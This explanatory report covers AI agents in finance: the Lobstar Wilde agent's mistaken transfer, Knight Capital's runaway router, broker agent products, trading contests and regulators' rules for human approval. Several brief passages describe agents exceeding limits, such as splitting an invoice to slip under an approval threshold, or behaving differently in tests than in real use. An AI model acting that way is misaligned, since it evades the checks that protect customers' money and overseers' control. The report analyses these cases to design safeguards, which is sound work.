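BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) reports a second explanation, that the agent confused 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, with 52.4 million. The prices are consistent with this, but a misplaced decimal point would have produced the agent's exact balance only by coincidence. Pash's account seems more likely because it explains why the agent transferred its entire balance, though it comes from the person who built the system.

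A cap on the value of each transfer would have stopped the payment, whereas an instruction to make no mistakes enforces no limit. If the wallet software had refused to send more than $500 without Pash's approval, the tip could have gone through and the rest would have stayed in the wallet. The cap would have had to cover every token, since a limit on SOL alone would have let the LOBSTAR transfer through. It would also have had to run outside the language model, where a crash or a misunderstanding couldn't change it.

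Finder recommends spending limits and manual approval to retail investors but says none of its advice would have stopped Lobstar Wilde, because the bot was not a customer of any of the platforms and nobody could react in time. This seems too pessimistic, since Pash could have set a spending limit two days earlier, even though he couldn't have reacted within seconds.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

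Even software without a language model can fail to track what it has already done. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million after a program failed to register that it had completed its customers' orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings in the commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

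Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. An old feature called Power Peg had also done this, using a counter to stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting once used to switch on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work. On 1 August seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

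The router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes in response to 212 customer orders. The often-quoted figure of four million is the number of completed trades, or almost 19,000 per customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

People had several chances to stop this. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

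Knight had humans on the loop, but it had given them no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran, so a clumsy shutdown after five minutes would probably have saved most of the money.

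The per-transaction cap that would have protected Lobstar Wilde's tokens would have done little to limit Knight's losses. Knight traded about 397 million shares in four million trades, or roughly 100 shares per trade, so an individual order would have looked harmless. Knight needed a limit on the running total, or a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in. An agent that can make one huge mistake or repeat a small one many times needs a per-transaction cap as well as one of these safeguards.

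### The market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule against this kind of failure. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that

- block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, for each customer and for the firm as a whole;
- block orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

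The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this differed from what was required.

The SEC found that Knight had position limits for some trading groups but no firm-wide limit that automatically stopped new orders. In its compliance reviews, Knight had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. According to the SEC's order, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

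Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the risk of such a loss gave Knight a much stronger reason to install good controls than the penalty did. But an earlier loss had not been enough to make Knight install them. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to produce live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not review more broadly how it would stop erroneous orders from other systems.

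The rule should matter for AI agents too, because its requirements depend on the orders a broker sends to market, not on who or what chose them. It covers customers who direct their own trading as well as brokers trading for themselves. But its controls mainly protect the broker and the market. An agent could put a customer's entire $5,000 into a failing company without breaking a credit limit or sending a duplicate order.

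### Agents in retail brokerage accounts

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a trading account. The customer chooses an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT, opens a separate account for it and deposits money. The agent can then follow instructions, such as to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls by 2% in a day.

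Some investors already use agents around the clock. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes Colin Edsman, whose Claude agents run from his laptop. One scans the market, another checks his positions before the close and a third writes a weekly report. An executive at the broker Moomoo estimated that agents could account for about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026.

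Finder read the disclosures for services from five companies and found that all five companies put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The table summarises its comparison. Finder earns money from some of the firms it features, but Robinhood's own terms match Finder's description.

| Service | Who watches the agent | Limits and alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | The customer; Robinhood does not supervise or audit connected agents | Separate account, a notification for every trade, a button to disconnect |
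| Public Agents | The customer, who must verify the instructions beforehand | The customer approves each agent before it starts; all activity stays inside Public's system |
| SoFi (Composer) | The customer; Composer doesn't monitor individual investments unless it agrees to in writing | The customer sets trading rules in advance and can test them on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer, who takes full responsibility for the trading | Separate sub-account, a cap on capital, a cap on each trade, a list of permitted assets |
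| Webull MCP Server | The customer, who must verify orders and monitor positions | Connects to the main account, with no separate sub-account described |

Coinbase has the best limits of the products compared here, because its cap on each trade addresses a single large mistake like Lobstar Wilde's and its cap on capital addresses repeated small ones. SoFi's product is less autonomous than the others. It carries out rules the customer has already seen, so the main risk is a bad rule. Webull appears to expose the most money to an error, though a customer could similarly limit the amount at risk by keeping little in the account.

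Coinbase also sells Coinbase Advisor, which is legally required to act in the customer's interest and needs approval before taking any action. The customer still takes full responsibility for the trades. Human approval and a registered adviser therefore don't necessarily shift the loss to the company.

### What Robinhood's safeguards do

Robinhood's launch announcement (2026) presents the separate account, the activity feed and the disconnect button as ways for customers to keep control. The separate account is probably the most useful because it limits losses even while the customer is asleep. An agent with access to $1,000 cannot lose the $50,000 in the customer's main account. The separate account does less to protect privacy, because the agent can still read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

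A notification arrives after the trade, so at best it puts the customer on the loop. Disconnecting the agent also leaves completed trades in place, since they were made with other investors and could hardly be undone. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing an unreleased version of its own agent, pausing or deleting the agent does not cancel orders it has already submitted. The customer version may differ.

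The employees' version also allowed automatic tasks to run as often as every minute, or 390 times in a normal New York trading day. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 placed a wrong trade, the agent would make about two errors a week. The same agreement allowed an employee to open the agent's account with borrowed money, in which case losses could exceed the deposit.

An agent can show the customer a preview before each trade, but the customer can tell it to go ahead without one. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for simulating an order, which returns warnings, and for placing it, so an agent may be able to skip the simulation. A broker could instead simulate every order itself and refuse those with serious warnings, so that the check would not depend on the agent's judgment.

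In September 2026 Robinhood added an agent inside its own app. Finder reports that users must approve the agent's trades unless they turn this setting off. Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside agents. It was also planning "Agent Loops", which would research and trade continuously or on a schedule. Having to approve every trade would defeat much of the purpose of such a loop, so many users will presumably switch approvals off.

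By then, about 200,000 customers had opened agent accounts, which had made more than $1.6 billion in trades. That averages about $8,000 in trades per account, which an agent could reach by buying and selling the same $1,000 four times. Neither Robinhood nor the other four companies appear to have published how often agents place trades that their owners did not intend.

### Why investor insurance does not pay

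American brokers often advertise membership of the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a non-profit body that protects customers when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, of which up to $250,000 can be cash.

Suppose an agent misreads an instruction and puts $10,000 into a stock that then falls by 60%. The customer still owns all the shares the agent bought, but they are now worth $4,000. If the broker went bankrupt and the shares were missing, SIPC would try to restore them or pay their value. It would not cover the $6,000 loss, because it does not insure against falling prices or bad advice.

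Crypto has even less protection. Robinhood's agents can now trade cryptocurrency, but under Robinhood's terms, SIPC does not cover cryptocurrency held through its crypto business. The SIPC membership logo on the app may lead a new user to think someone will refund an agent's mistake, but the insurance does not cover such mistakes.

In a dispute, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's request with what the agent did. This could show, for example, that the agent sold all of a holding when the customer had asked it to sell half. But Robinhood says it is not responsible for losses from an agent's decisions, so proving the error does not entitle the customer to a refund under those terms.

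### Alpha Arena and the problem of luck

The best-known public test of whether trading agents make money is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company Nof1. In the first season, Nof1 gave six language models the same prompts and $10,000 each of its own money, so it bore the losses. The models traded crypto derivatives for just over two weeks, until 3 November 2025, apparently with no human in the loop.

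ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Their ranking changed during the contest. A snapshot in Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* shows DeepSeek leading, up 46%, and GPT-5 down 75%. From then until the end, DeepSeek lost about 28% of its balance and GPT-5 gained about 65%, so an investor who started copying DeepSeek at the time of the snapshot would have done worse than one who copied GPT-5.

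ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* reports that the next season, Season 1.5, put $320,000 into several competitions and added American shares. The two-week season ended in early December 2025. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that an undisclosed version of Grok won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four competitions. GPT-5.1 came second. Older versions of Grok and GPT had been the bottom two a month earlier. No results from a later season seem to be available.

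Two weeks is far too short to measure trading skill. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of *μ* a year, with a yearly standard deviation of *σ*. After *T* years, the uncertainty in its measured average is *σ*/√*T*, so the ratio of skill to noise is *μ*√*T*/*σ*. Researchers usually want a ratio of about 2 before they rule out luck. An agent with an edge of 10% a year and a standard deviation of 20% would be very good, but it would need 16 years to reach that ratio. After two weeks, its ratio would be about 0.1.

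Luck could easily explain Qwen's win. If a crypto trader's returns have a standard deviation of 80% over a year, the standard deviation over two weeks is about 16%. The best of six such traders with no skill would gain about 20% on average if their results were independent. Qwen gained 22%. The models all traded in the same market, so their results were not really independent, but this also means the season tested them in only one set of market conditions.

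Grok's four profitable competitions are a little more impressive. A model with an even chance of profit in each would make money in all four about 6% of the time. With eight such models, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%, even if each model's four results were independent. The competitions ran over the same fortnight, so one lucky view of the market could have helped Grok in all of them.

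Nof1 did not claim to have settled the question. Its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season as a search for biases and default behaviour, and promises more statistical rigour later. Short contests are better suited to that aim. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more than the others, while Claude rarely did. The losses also show how much risk the models took. An agent that can lose 59% in just over two weeks is unsuitable for most people's savings, even if it has some skill.

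Counting execution errors, such as trades that contradict the model's own stated plan, would also be useful. A model that trades 20 times a day makes 280 trades in two weeks, which is enough to estimate a rough error rate even when the profit figure is mostly noise. Nof1 says all trades and model outputs are open to verification, so outsiders could probably count these errors themselves.

Longer tests have not been encouraging, although the clearest one involves betting. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports on KellyBench, in which the start-up General Reasoning gave eight AI systems historical data and had them bet through a simulated Premier League season. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all lost money. Bookmakers build a margin into their odds, so a bettor needs some skill to break even, whereas an investor can do reasonably well by simply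 holding a broad range of shares.

Success stories from individual customers are weaker evidence than the contests. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor, told the Hindustan Times that an agent had helped him turn $3,000 into $8,000 at Public within a few months. If only 1% of 200,000 customers more than doubled their money by luck, 2,000 people would have a story like his. Customers who lost half their money are also less likely to talk to a reporter.

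### Questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about trading agents. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, asked which safeguards the SEC requires and whether it had approved any of the services. They also asked when an AI developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents might act on hallucinated information or all trade in the same direction at once.

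The most important question for customers is probably whether a broker's duties change when the customer uses someone else's agent. Robinhood describes connected agents as third-party tools that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit". This is reasonable for an agent that a customer has built and connected. Finder reports that the same disclaimer applies to the agent in Robinhood's own app, where it is less convincing because Robinhood provides the tools and the connection to the market.

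The letter asked for answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have replied publicly. The signatories are in the House minority, so they have little power to force a reply. In October the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*).

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, says existing rules apply to AI. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* quotes its chief information officer, Steve Randich, as saying that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". He wants each firm to have people who are accountable for its AI processes and look at the results. This is clear enough for a broker's own systems, but it doesn't settle how much a broker must supervise a customer's agent.

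Britain's Financial Conduct Authority holds a regulated firm responsible for compliance whether it builds an AI system or gets it from a supplier, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A technology company may also need authorisation if its agents give financial advice. The regulator wants firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. A broker that meets these expectations may still not have to compensate a customer for a bad trade.

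A fair arrangement might leave customers with losses from the strategy they chose and make the broker pay when an agent breaks a recorded instruction or a limit. If brokers had to refund every unsuccessful trade, customers could take reckless bets, keep the gains and blame the agent for the losses. But a customer who asks an agent to sell 10 shares has not chosen to sell 1,000. Brokers can build the limits, and having to pay for such errors would give them a financial reason to make those limits work.

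It would be easy to check whether an agent had obeyed an order for 10 shares, but many instructions are vaguer. Robinhood's launch announcement suggests that an agent could regularly move a customer's money "toward the strongest opportunities" in AI or semiconductors. Almost any purchase of a technology stock would fit that instruction, so a customer who lost money would find it very hard to show that the agent had disobeyed.

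## AI agents in banks and the supervisors' rules for human approval

Someone who connects an agent to a brokerage account mostly risks their own money, but an agent inside a bank can misdirect a customer's money or freeze an account without the customer ever learning that an agent was involved. Banks also answer to supervisors, who can ask how the banks control their agents. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, advised firms to decide in advance when an agent must ask a person for approval. The Bank of England doubts that people can approve everything agents do.

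### Agents in use and on trial

Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents in the financial sector said they were actively adopting agents. This includes 29% who were only piloting them and 23% who were scaling them up or using them to transform their work.

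PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) gives a much higher figure, reporting that 95% of large financial firms have widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes. This figure covers far more than agents, presumably including tools that summarise documents for analysts but take no action.

Banks are most cautious about using AI where a decision directly affects a customer. The Financial Stability Board's draft advice, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes rapid progress in fraud detection, document processing and internal controls, but slower adoption for core financial decisions, partly because banks can't always explain how a model reached its answer. Many of the systems in the draft are older kinds of AI, such as credit-scoring models, which produce a number but take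 no action.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that major banks are increasingly building agents into fraud detection and payments. An agent might flag a suspicious payment for an analyst, who can correct a mistake before the customer notices, or it might hold the payment itself, so the customer discovers the mistake when the payment is declined at a shop till. The adoption figures don't distinguish between these two arrangements.

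They don't measure errors either, and a bank could easily make a fraud agent's error rate sound better than it is. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its agent stops 90% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the honest ones. It stops 900 fraudulent payments and 4,995 honest ones, so about 85% of the payments it stops are honest. The bank could still truthfully say that the agent handles 99.5% of honest payments correctly. Stopping honest payments by mistake may be tolerable if customers can release them in seconds from their phones.

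National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises the 19 October 2026 findings of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on how firms manage their AI systems. Some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge a decision. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving new uses of AI. The FCA refers only to "some firms", so it is unclear how common these faults are.

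The FCA also praised a firm that used AI to refine its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, the firm tested it on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. That was a sensible test of clarity, but a clear letter can still give the wrong reason for refusing a refund. The firm would need to compare the letters with the case files to find out how often that happened.

### The FSB's twelve practices

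The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its draft on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), led the work (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Four of the 12 practices concern the whole organisation, and eight concern individual uses of AI. The last column of the table applies each practice to a hypothetical agent that prepares payments to suppliers.

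| Practice | What the firm should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction | Align AI with the firm's business model, strategy and appetite for risk | The board decides whether agents may move money at all |
| 2. Governance and accountability | Define who is responsible for what | A named manager answers for the agent's payments |
| 3. Risk management and documentation | Include AI in the firm's risk management and keep records of its use | The bank records the agent's tasks and permissions |
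| 4. Adaptability | Keep skills and controls up to date | Staff change the controls after a near miss |
| 5. Risk assessment | Assess how important and risky each use is, at the start and later | The bank reassesses the agent when it gains a new tool |
| 6. Selection | Choose a system that suits the task and its risks | Ordinary code does the sums and a language model reads the invoices |
| 7. Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete, reliable and secure | Staff keep suppliers' bank details current |
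| 8. Explainability | Prefer systems that people can understand, or add other controls | The approver sees the invoice behind each payment |
| 9. Performance | Test and monitor in proportion to the risk | The bank counts wrong payments per 1,000 |
| 10. Human oversight | Match oversight to the use and the type of AI | A person approves payments that meet set conditions |
| 11. Cyber and technology risk | Include AI in security tests and share information about threats | The bank rehearses an attack with a forged invoice |
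| 12. Outside suppliers | Manage dependence on other companies' AI | Payments continue if the model's supplier has an outage |

The practices aren't binding. The FSB calls them a menu and says it does not intend them as an international standard. A small bank may use only the ones relevant to it, and every firm must still follow its local laws. The law firm Skadden still expects the practices to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). A bank that lets agents make payments without a rule for human approval might then have to explain to its supervisor why it ignored the advice.

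The FSB also wants firms to consider the risks of not adopting AI, including a reduced ability to detect cyber threats. This concern is reasonable for fraud detection, where people working through a queue by hand may get to a stolen card too late. But an agent can detect a suspicious payment quickly without permission to make payments itself, so the concern is little help in deciding how much freedom an agent needs.

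### When an agent must ask

The June draft proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as financial transactions above certain thresholds. The final version goes further. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set their own clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and that more intensive oversight will be critical for higher-risk uses.

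According to the Greek outlet Infocom, the level of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, adds reversibility and uncertainty. Pan gives two examples, an agent that assembles documents and a large transfer to a new recipient. The table applies the FSB's criteria and reversibility to versions of both examples.

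| Criterion | Assembling a loan file | Paying £80,000 to a new recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Importance and risk | A missing document could distort a decision that a person still has to make | The customer or the bank could lose the whole sum |
| Autonomy | The agent can copy documents into the file but can't send them to anyone | The agent can release the money |
| Complexity | It follows a checklist | It has to judge whether the invoice and the recipient are genuine |
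| Explainability | Anyone can compare the file with the checklist | A convincing explanation may rest on a forged invoice |
| Reversibility | Staff can add the missing document | The recipient may already have moved the money |
| Sensible trigger | Ask when documents are missing or contradict each other | Ask every time, before the payment leaves |

Preparing the loan file is low-risk only while the agent's permissions remain narrow. If the agent could also email the file, one mistake could send a customer's tax returns to a stranger, and no one could undo that. The credit officer may also be unable to tell that the agent left out a letter about the applicant's other debts. Reviewing a sample of files would suit this task, provided the reviewer checks them against the original records.

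Human approval of a payment is useful only if the approver checks it against information the agent did not supply. An approver who reads only the agent's summary of a forged invoice will probably approve the payment. Phoning the supplier on a number from earlier records would be a better check, since a forger can put a false number on the invoice.

Thresholds can cover most of the money with relatively few approvals. Suppose a bank's agents prepare 10,000 payments a day, as follows.

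| Size of payment | Number | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £1,000 | 9,000 | £200 | £1.8 million |
| £1,000 to £50,000 | 900 | £10,000 | £9 million |
| Over £50,000 | 100 | £200,000 | £20 million |

If people approve only payments over £50,000, they review 1% of the payments but about 65% of the money. The other £10.8 million a day depends on automatic checks. Also requiring approval for payments to new recipients would catch some smaller frauds, though a bank that pays many new recipients each day would need more staff.

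An approval threshold can also fail if the agent splits payments. An agent told to pay suppliers promptly might split an £80,000 invoice into two payments of £40,000 because neither needs approval. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, since splitting the invoice gets the supplier paid sooner. The bank can prevent this by applying the limit to the total paid to each recipient over a week.

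An agent's uncertainty is a weaker trigger for human approval than the size of the payment or the age of the recipient's account. Uncertainty may lead an agent to flag an illegible invoice, but an agent that has accepted a good forgery won't flag it. The bank can use ordinary code to check the amount and the recipient's history, regardless of how the agent judged the invoice.

### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

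In its June draft, the FSB said firms could consider adapting their personnel controls to agents, treating them as "synthetic employees", according to TechCentral. CNA reports stronger wording, that firms *should* treat AI this way. The final version drops the idea, and the FSB now says that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

The comparison with employees was useful in practice. A bank gives a new clerk a login, a manager and access to the systems the job requires, and can withdraw that access. These controls also work for an AI agent, whether or not it thinks like a person, so banks have good reason to keep them.

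An agent's track record is a more misleading guide to trust than a clerk's. A clerk who has handled 1,000 ordinary invoices well will probably notice that the next one is strange and ask about it. An agent with the same record may process the strange invoice like all the others. The agent's record can also suddenly become outdated. PYMNTS quotes the final report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially when they get new tools or prompts. After such a change, a bank should test the agent again before relying on its earlier results.

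Treating agents as employees could also weaken the common rule that one employee prepares a payment and another approves it. Two copies of the same model may well make the same mistakes, so a bank that counted them as two employees would formally comply with the rule but lose much of its protection.

### Singapore's safeguards at runtime

Singapore's approach focuses on what agents do while they are running. In its risk-management guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) urges firms to apply controls in proportion to their risks and use of AI. The Business Times reports that MAS's Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework gives more detailed guidance on how firms can authorise agents' actions, record them and escalate them for human review.

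A bank could do this with separate software that allows each proposed payment, blocks it or passes it to a person, and records the result. The FSB's triggers would then be fixed rules outside the language model, like the cap that would have protected Lobstar Wilde's tokens.

Permissions can also become outdated. When Pan asked an executive of a large international bank whether the bank could change an agent's permissions as soon as circumstances changed, the executive called this a hard question that needed more study. For example, an agent might be allowed to pay up to £20,000 to any existing supplier when a criminal breaks into one supplier's email account. If a risk manager can remove that supplier from the agent's list only at a weekly meeting, the agent may keep paying the criminal until then.

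Pan argues that banks should measure whether each approval point catches material problems or merely adds delay. They have a financial reason to do so, since McKinsey found that human oversight made up 70–75% of one banking agent's variable running costs. But banks can't judge an approval step only by how often staff change the agent's proposals. If staff change only 5 of 5,000 proposed payments, the agent may be very reliable or the staff may not be reading them. A bank that removed the step because of that low rate might therefore lose a useful check.

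### Parliament's complaint and the Bank of England's reply

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial policy, accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that exposed the public to potential serious harm. Its chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe the financial sector was ready for a major AI-related incident, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

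Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in April and described the Bank as proactive in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations and working with other countries to understand how agents might affect trading.

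The reply only partly answers the committee, although it shows that the Bank had done some work. A simulation may help the Bank work out which rules it needs, but it doesn't protect anyone until the Bank or a firm acts on the results.

Three months later, Breeden moved some way towards the committee's view. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in Portugal on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026) called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. The speech announced no new rules, and Breeden's most immediate worry was cyber attacks.

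Her doubt is compatible with the FSB's advice, which asks for approval at set points rather than for every action. The harder problem is how to control the actions between those points. Breeden gave the example of a consumer who asks an agent to "refill my fridge". Such an agent would be pointless if the consumer had to approve every item. Consumers have so far mostly used agents for recommendations and paid for things themselves, but companies are working to automate payment too.

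The consumer could instead approve a mandate that names the permitted shops, sets a weekly spending limit and expires after a few months. With a limit of £100, an agent that bought the wrong things for four weeks could waste at most £400. But the consumer would be approving purchases before the agent had chosen them. Breeden said regulators and industry still had to settle how users give secure consent for multiple transactions and who pays for the erroneous ones.

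The FCA proposed no new rules in its October publication. It expects firms to apply existing requirements and to ensure that human oversight is meaningful rather than a formality. This may well be enough when a bank's agent sends a misleading letter, because one firm is clearly responsible. It is less adequate if hundreds of agents at different firms each follow their rules but together cause a market crash.

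### Agents that sell together

Breeden warned that agents which respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could make markets more volatile in a crisis. She also said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, so her warning is about the future. The Bank is working on a simulated market, called Project Logos, to find out which features of an agent's design could lead to herding. Its partners are Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks.

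Agents that behave similarly can be dangerous even if each one rarely sells. Suppose each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of selling on a given day, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is *ρ*. The variance of the share that sells is then *p*(1 − *p*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*]. If *p* is 10%, an average of 10% of the agents sell each day, but the size of the swings around that average depends heavily on *ρ*.

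| Correlation | Standard deviation with 100 agents | Standard deviation with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |
| 0.2 | 13.7 percentage points | 13.4 percentage points |
| 1 | 30 percentage points | 30 percentage points |

If the agents decide independently, adding more of them makes the market steadier. If their decisions are even modestly correlated, adding more barely helps. If they all behave identically, the market has no sales on 90% of days and every agent sells on the other 10%. In all three cases, a bank that tested its own agent would see it sell on 10% of days, which looks reasonable.

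Agents can sell at the same time because they react alike to the same news or because they copy one another's trades. Using different models and instructions might make their reactions to news less alike, but would do less to prevent copying if every agent treats falling prices as a reason to sell. Researchers can separate the two causes in a simulation by giving agents the same news, first with other agents' trades hidden and then with them visible.

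Researchers also need to distinguish harmful herding from a sensible shared reaction. If a company admits that its accounts are false, for example, most investors should sell its shares. One test is to give each simulated agent different information about a share whose true value the researchers know. If agents ignore good private information to follow the crowd, and the price moves away from the true value, that is better evidence of harmful herding than the number of sales.

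Researchers can easily rerun simulations of trading agents and change one feature at a time, which they can't do in a real market. But the results may depend on the prompts researchers write, and trading firms keep their own prompts and strategies secret. Breeden also noted evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations. A simulation can therefore show that a particular design could cause a crash, but it can't by itself show how likely a crash is in a real market.

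Breeden suggested examining whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. For example, an agent might accept a slightly lower profit to avoid selling into a panic. A firm that did this alone could lose money to competitors whose agents sold first, so the idea would probably require a rule for all firms. That rule would be hard to write, because an agent that didn't sell in a genuine decline would harm the savers whose money it manages.

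### Stopping the whole market

The Bank is also exploring whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These would be similar to kill switches or to the circuit breakers that many exchanges already use to pause trading when prices move too far.

The argument for letting an exchange or regulator shut down firms' agents is that it can see more of the market than a single firm can, and can stop several firms at once. A firm can disconnect its own agent, as Knight Capital should have done much sooner, but it cannot see what other firms' agents are doing. Firms that are each within their limits may reasonably keep their agents running while their combined selling pushes prices down.

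Stopping only the AI agents could make it harder for everyone else to sell. Suppose a market has 1,000 sell orders and 600 buy orders, all for the same number of shares, and agents placed 500 of the sell orders and 450 of the buy orders. Without the agents, there would be 500 sell orders and only 150 buy orders. The proportion of sell orders that could be filled would fall from 60% to 30%, even though the agents had placed more sell orders than buy orders.

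The exchange would also have to know which orders came from agents. Brokers could label them, but it is unclear how they should label an order that an agent recommended and a person approved with one click. A shutdown would stop some agents halfway through a strategy, for example after buying shares but before making the trade meant to limit the risk. Traders who expected a shutdown might also rush to sell beforehand.

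An ordinary circuit breaker avoids the labelling problem because it pauses everyone, whatever caused the fall. It also gives people time to check whether the news is real and their agents are working properly. A separate switch for AI would be worth adding only if authorities could identify the faulty agents within minutes and stop them without removing buyers the market needs.

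## Tests of agents on professional tasks and over months of bookkeeping

To decide when its agent must ask for approval, a bank needs to know how often the agent is wrong. Banks, brokers and law firms have published very little about their agents' error rates, so most evidence comes from tests in which researchers give agents realistic tasks and grade the results. A typical task would take a person an hour or two. A continuously running agent has to work correctly for months, and few tests cover that long a period, even in simulation.

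### Banking and law in APEX-Agents

Mercor, a company that sells expert-written training data to AI developers, runs several of the main tests. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks, divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals first spent 5 to 10 days acting out each project, producing an average of 166 files. An agent receives one request and has to find what it needs in those files, using ordinary office software but no web search. In one of the shorter tasks, the agent has to work out a company's price-earnings ratio from a share price in one file and earnings in another.

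The tasks have about four criteria on average, and the agent passes a task only if it meets all of them. A language model grades the work. In a sample, its grades matched those of human graders on 98.5% of the criteria.

The test has no human pass rate, so it is unclear how many tasks a competent banker or lawyer would pass under the same rules. Vidgen and colleagues had professionals who hadn't written the tasks redo 96 of them, at an average of 1.37 hours per task, but this was to check that the tasks were feasible and fairly graded.

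In the first results, from January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 24.0% of tasks correctly on a single try and 13.4% on all eight tries. The low scores were partly by design, since the task writers could test their drafts on leading models and make the tasks harder.

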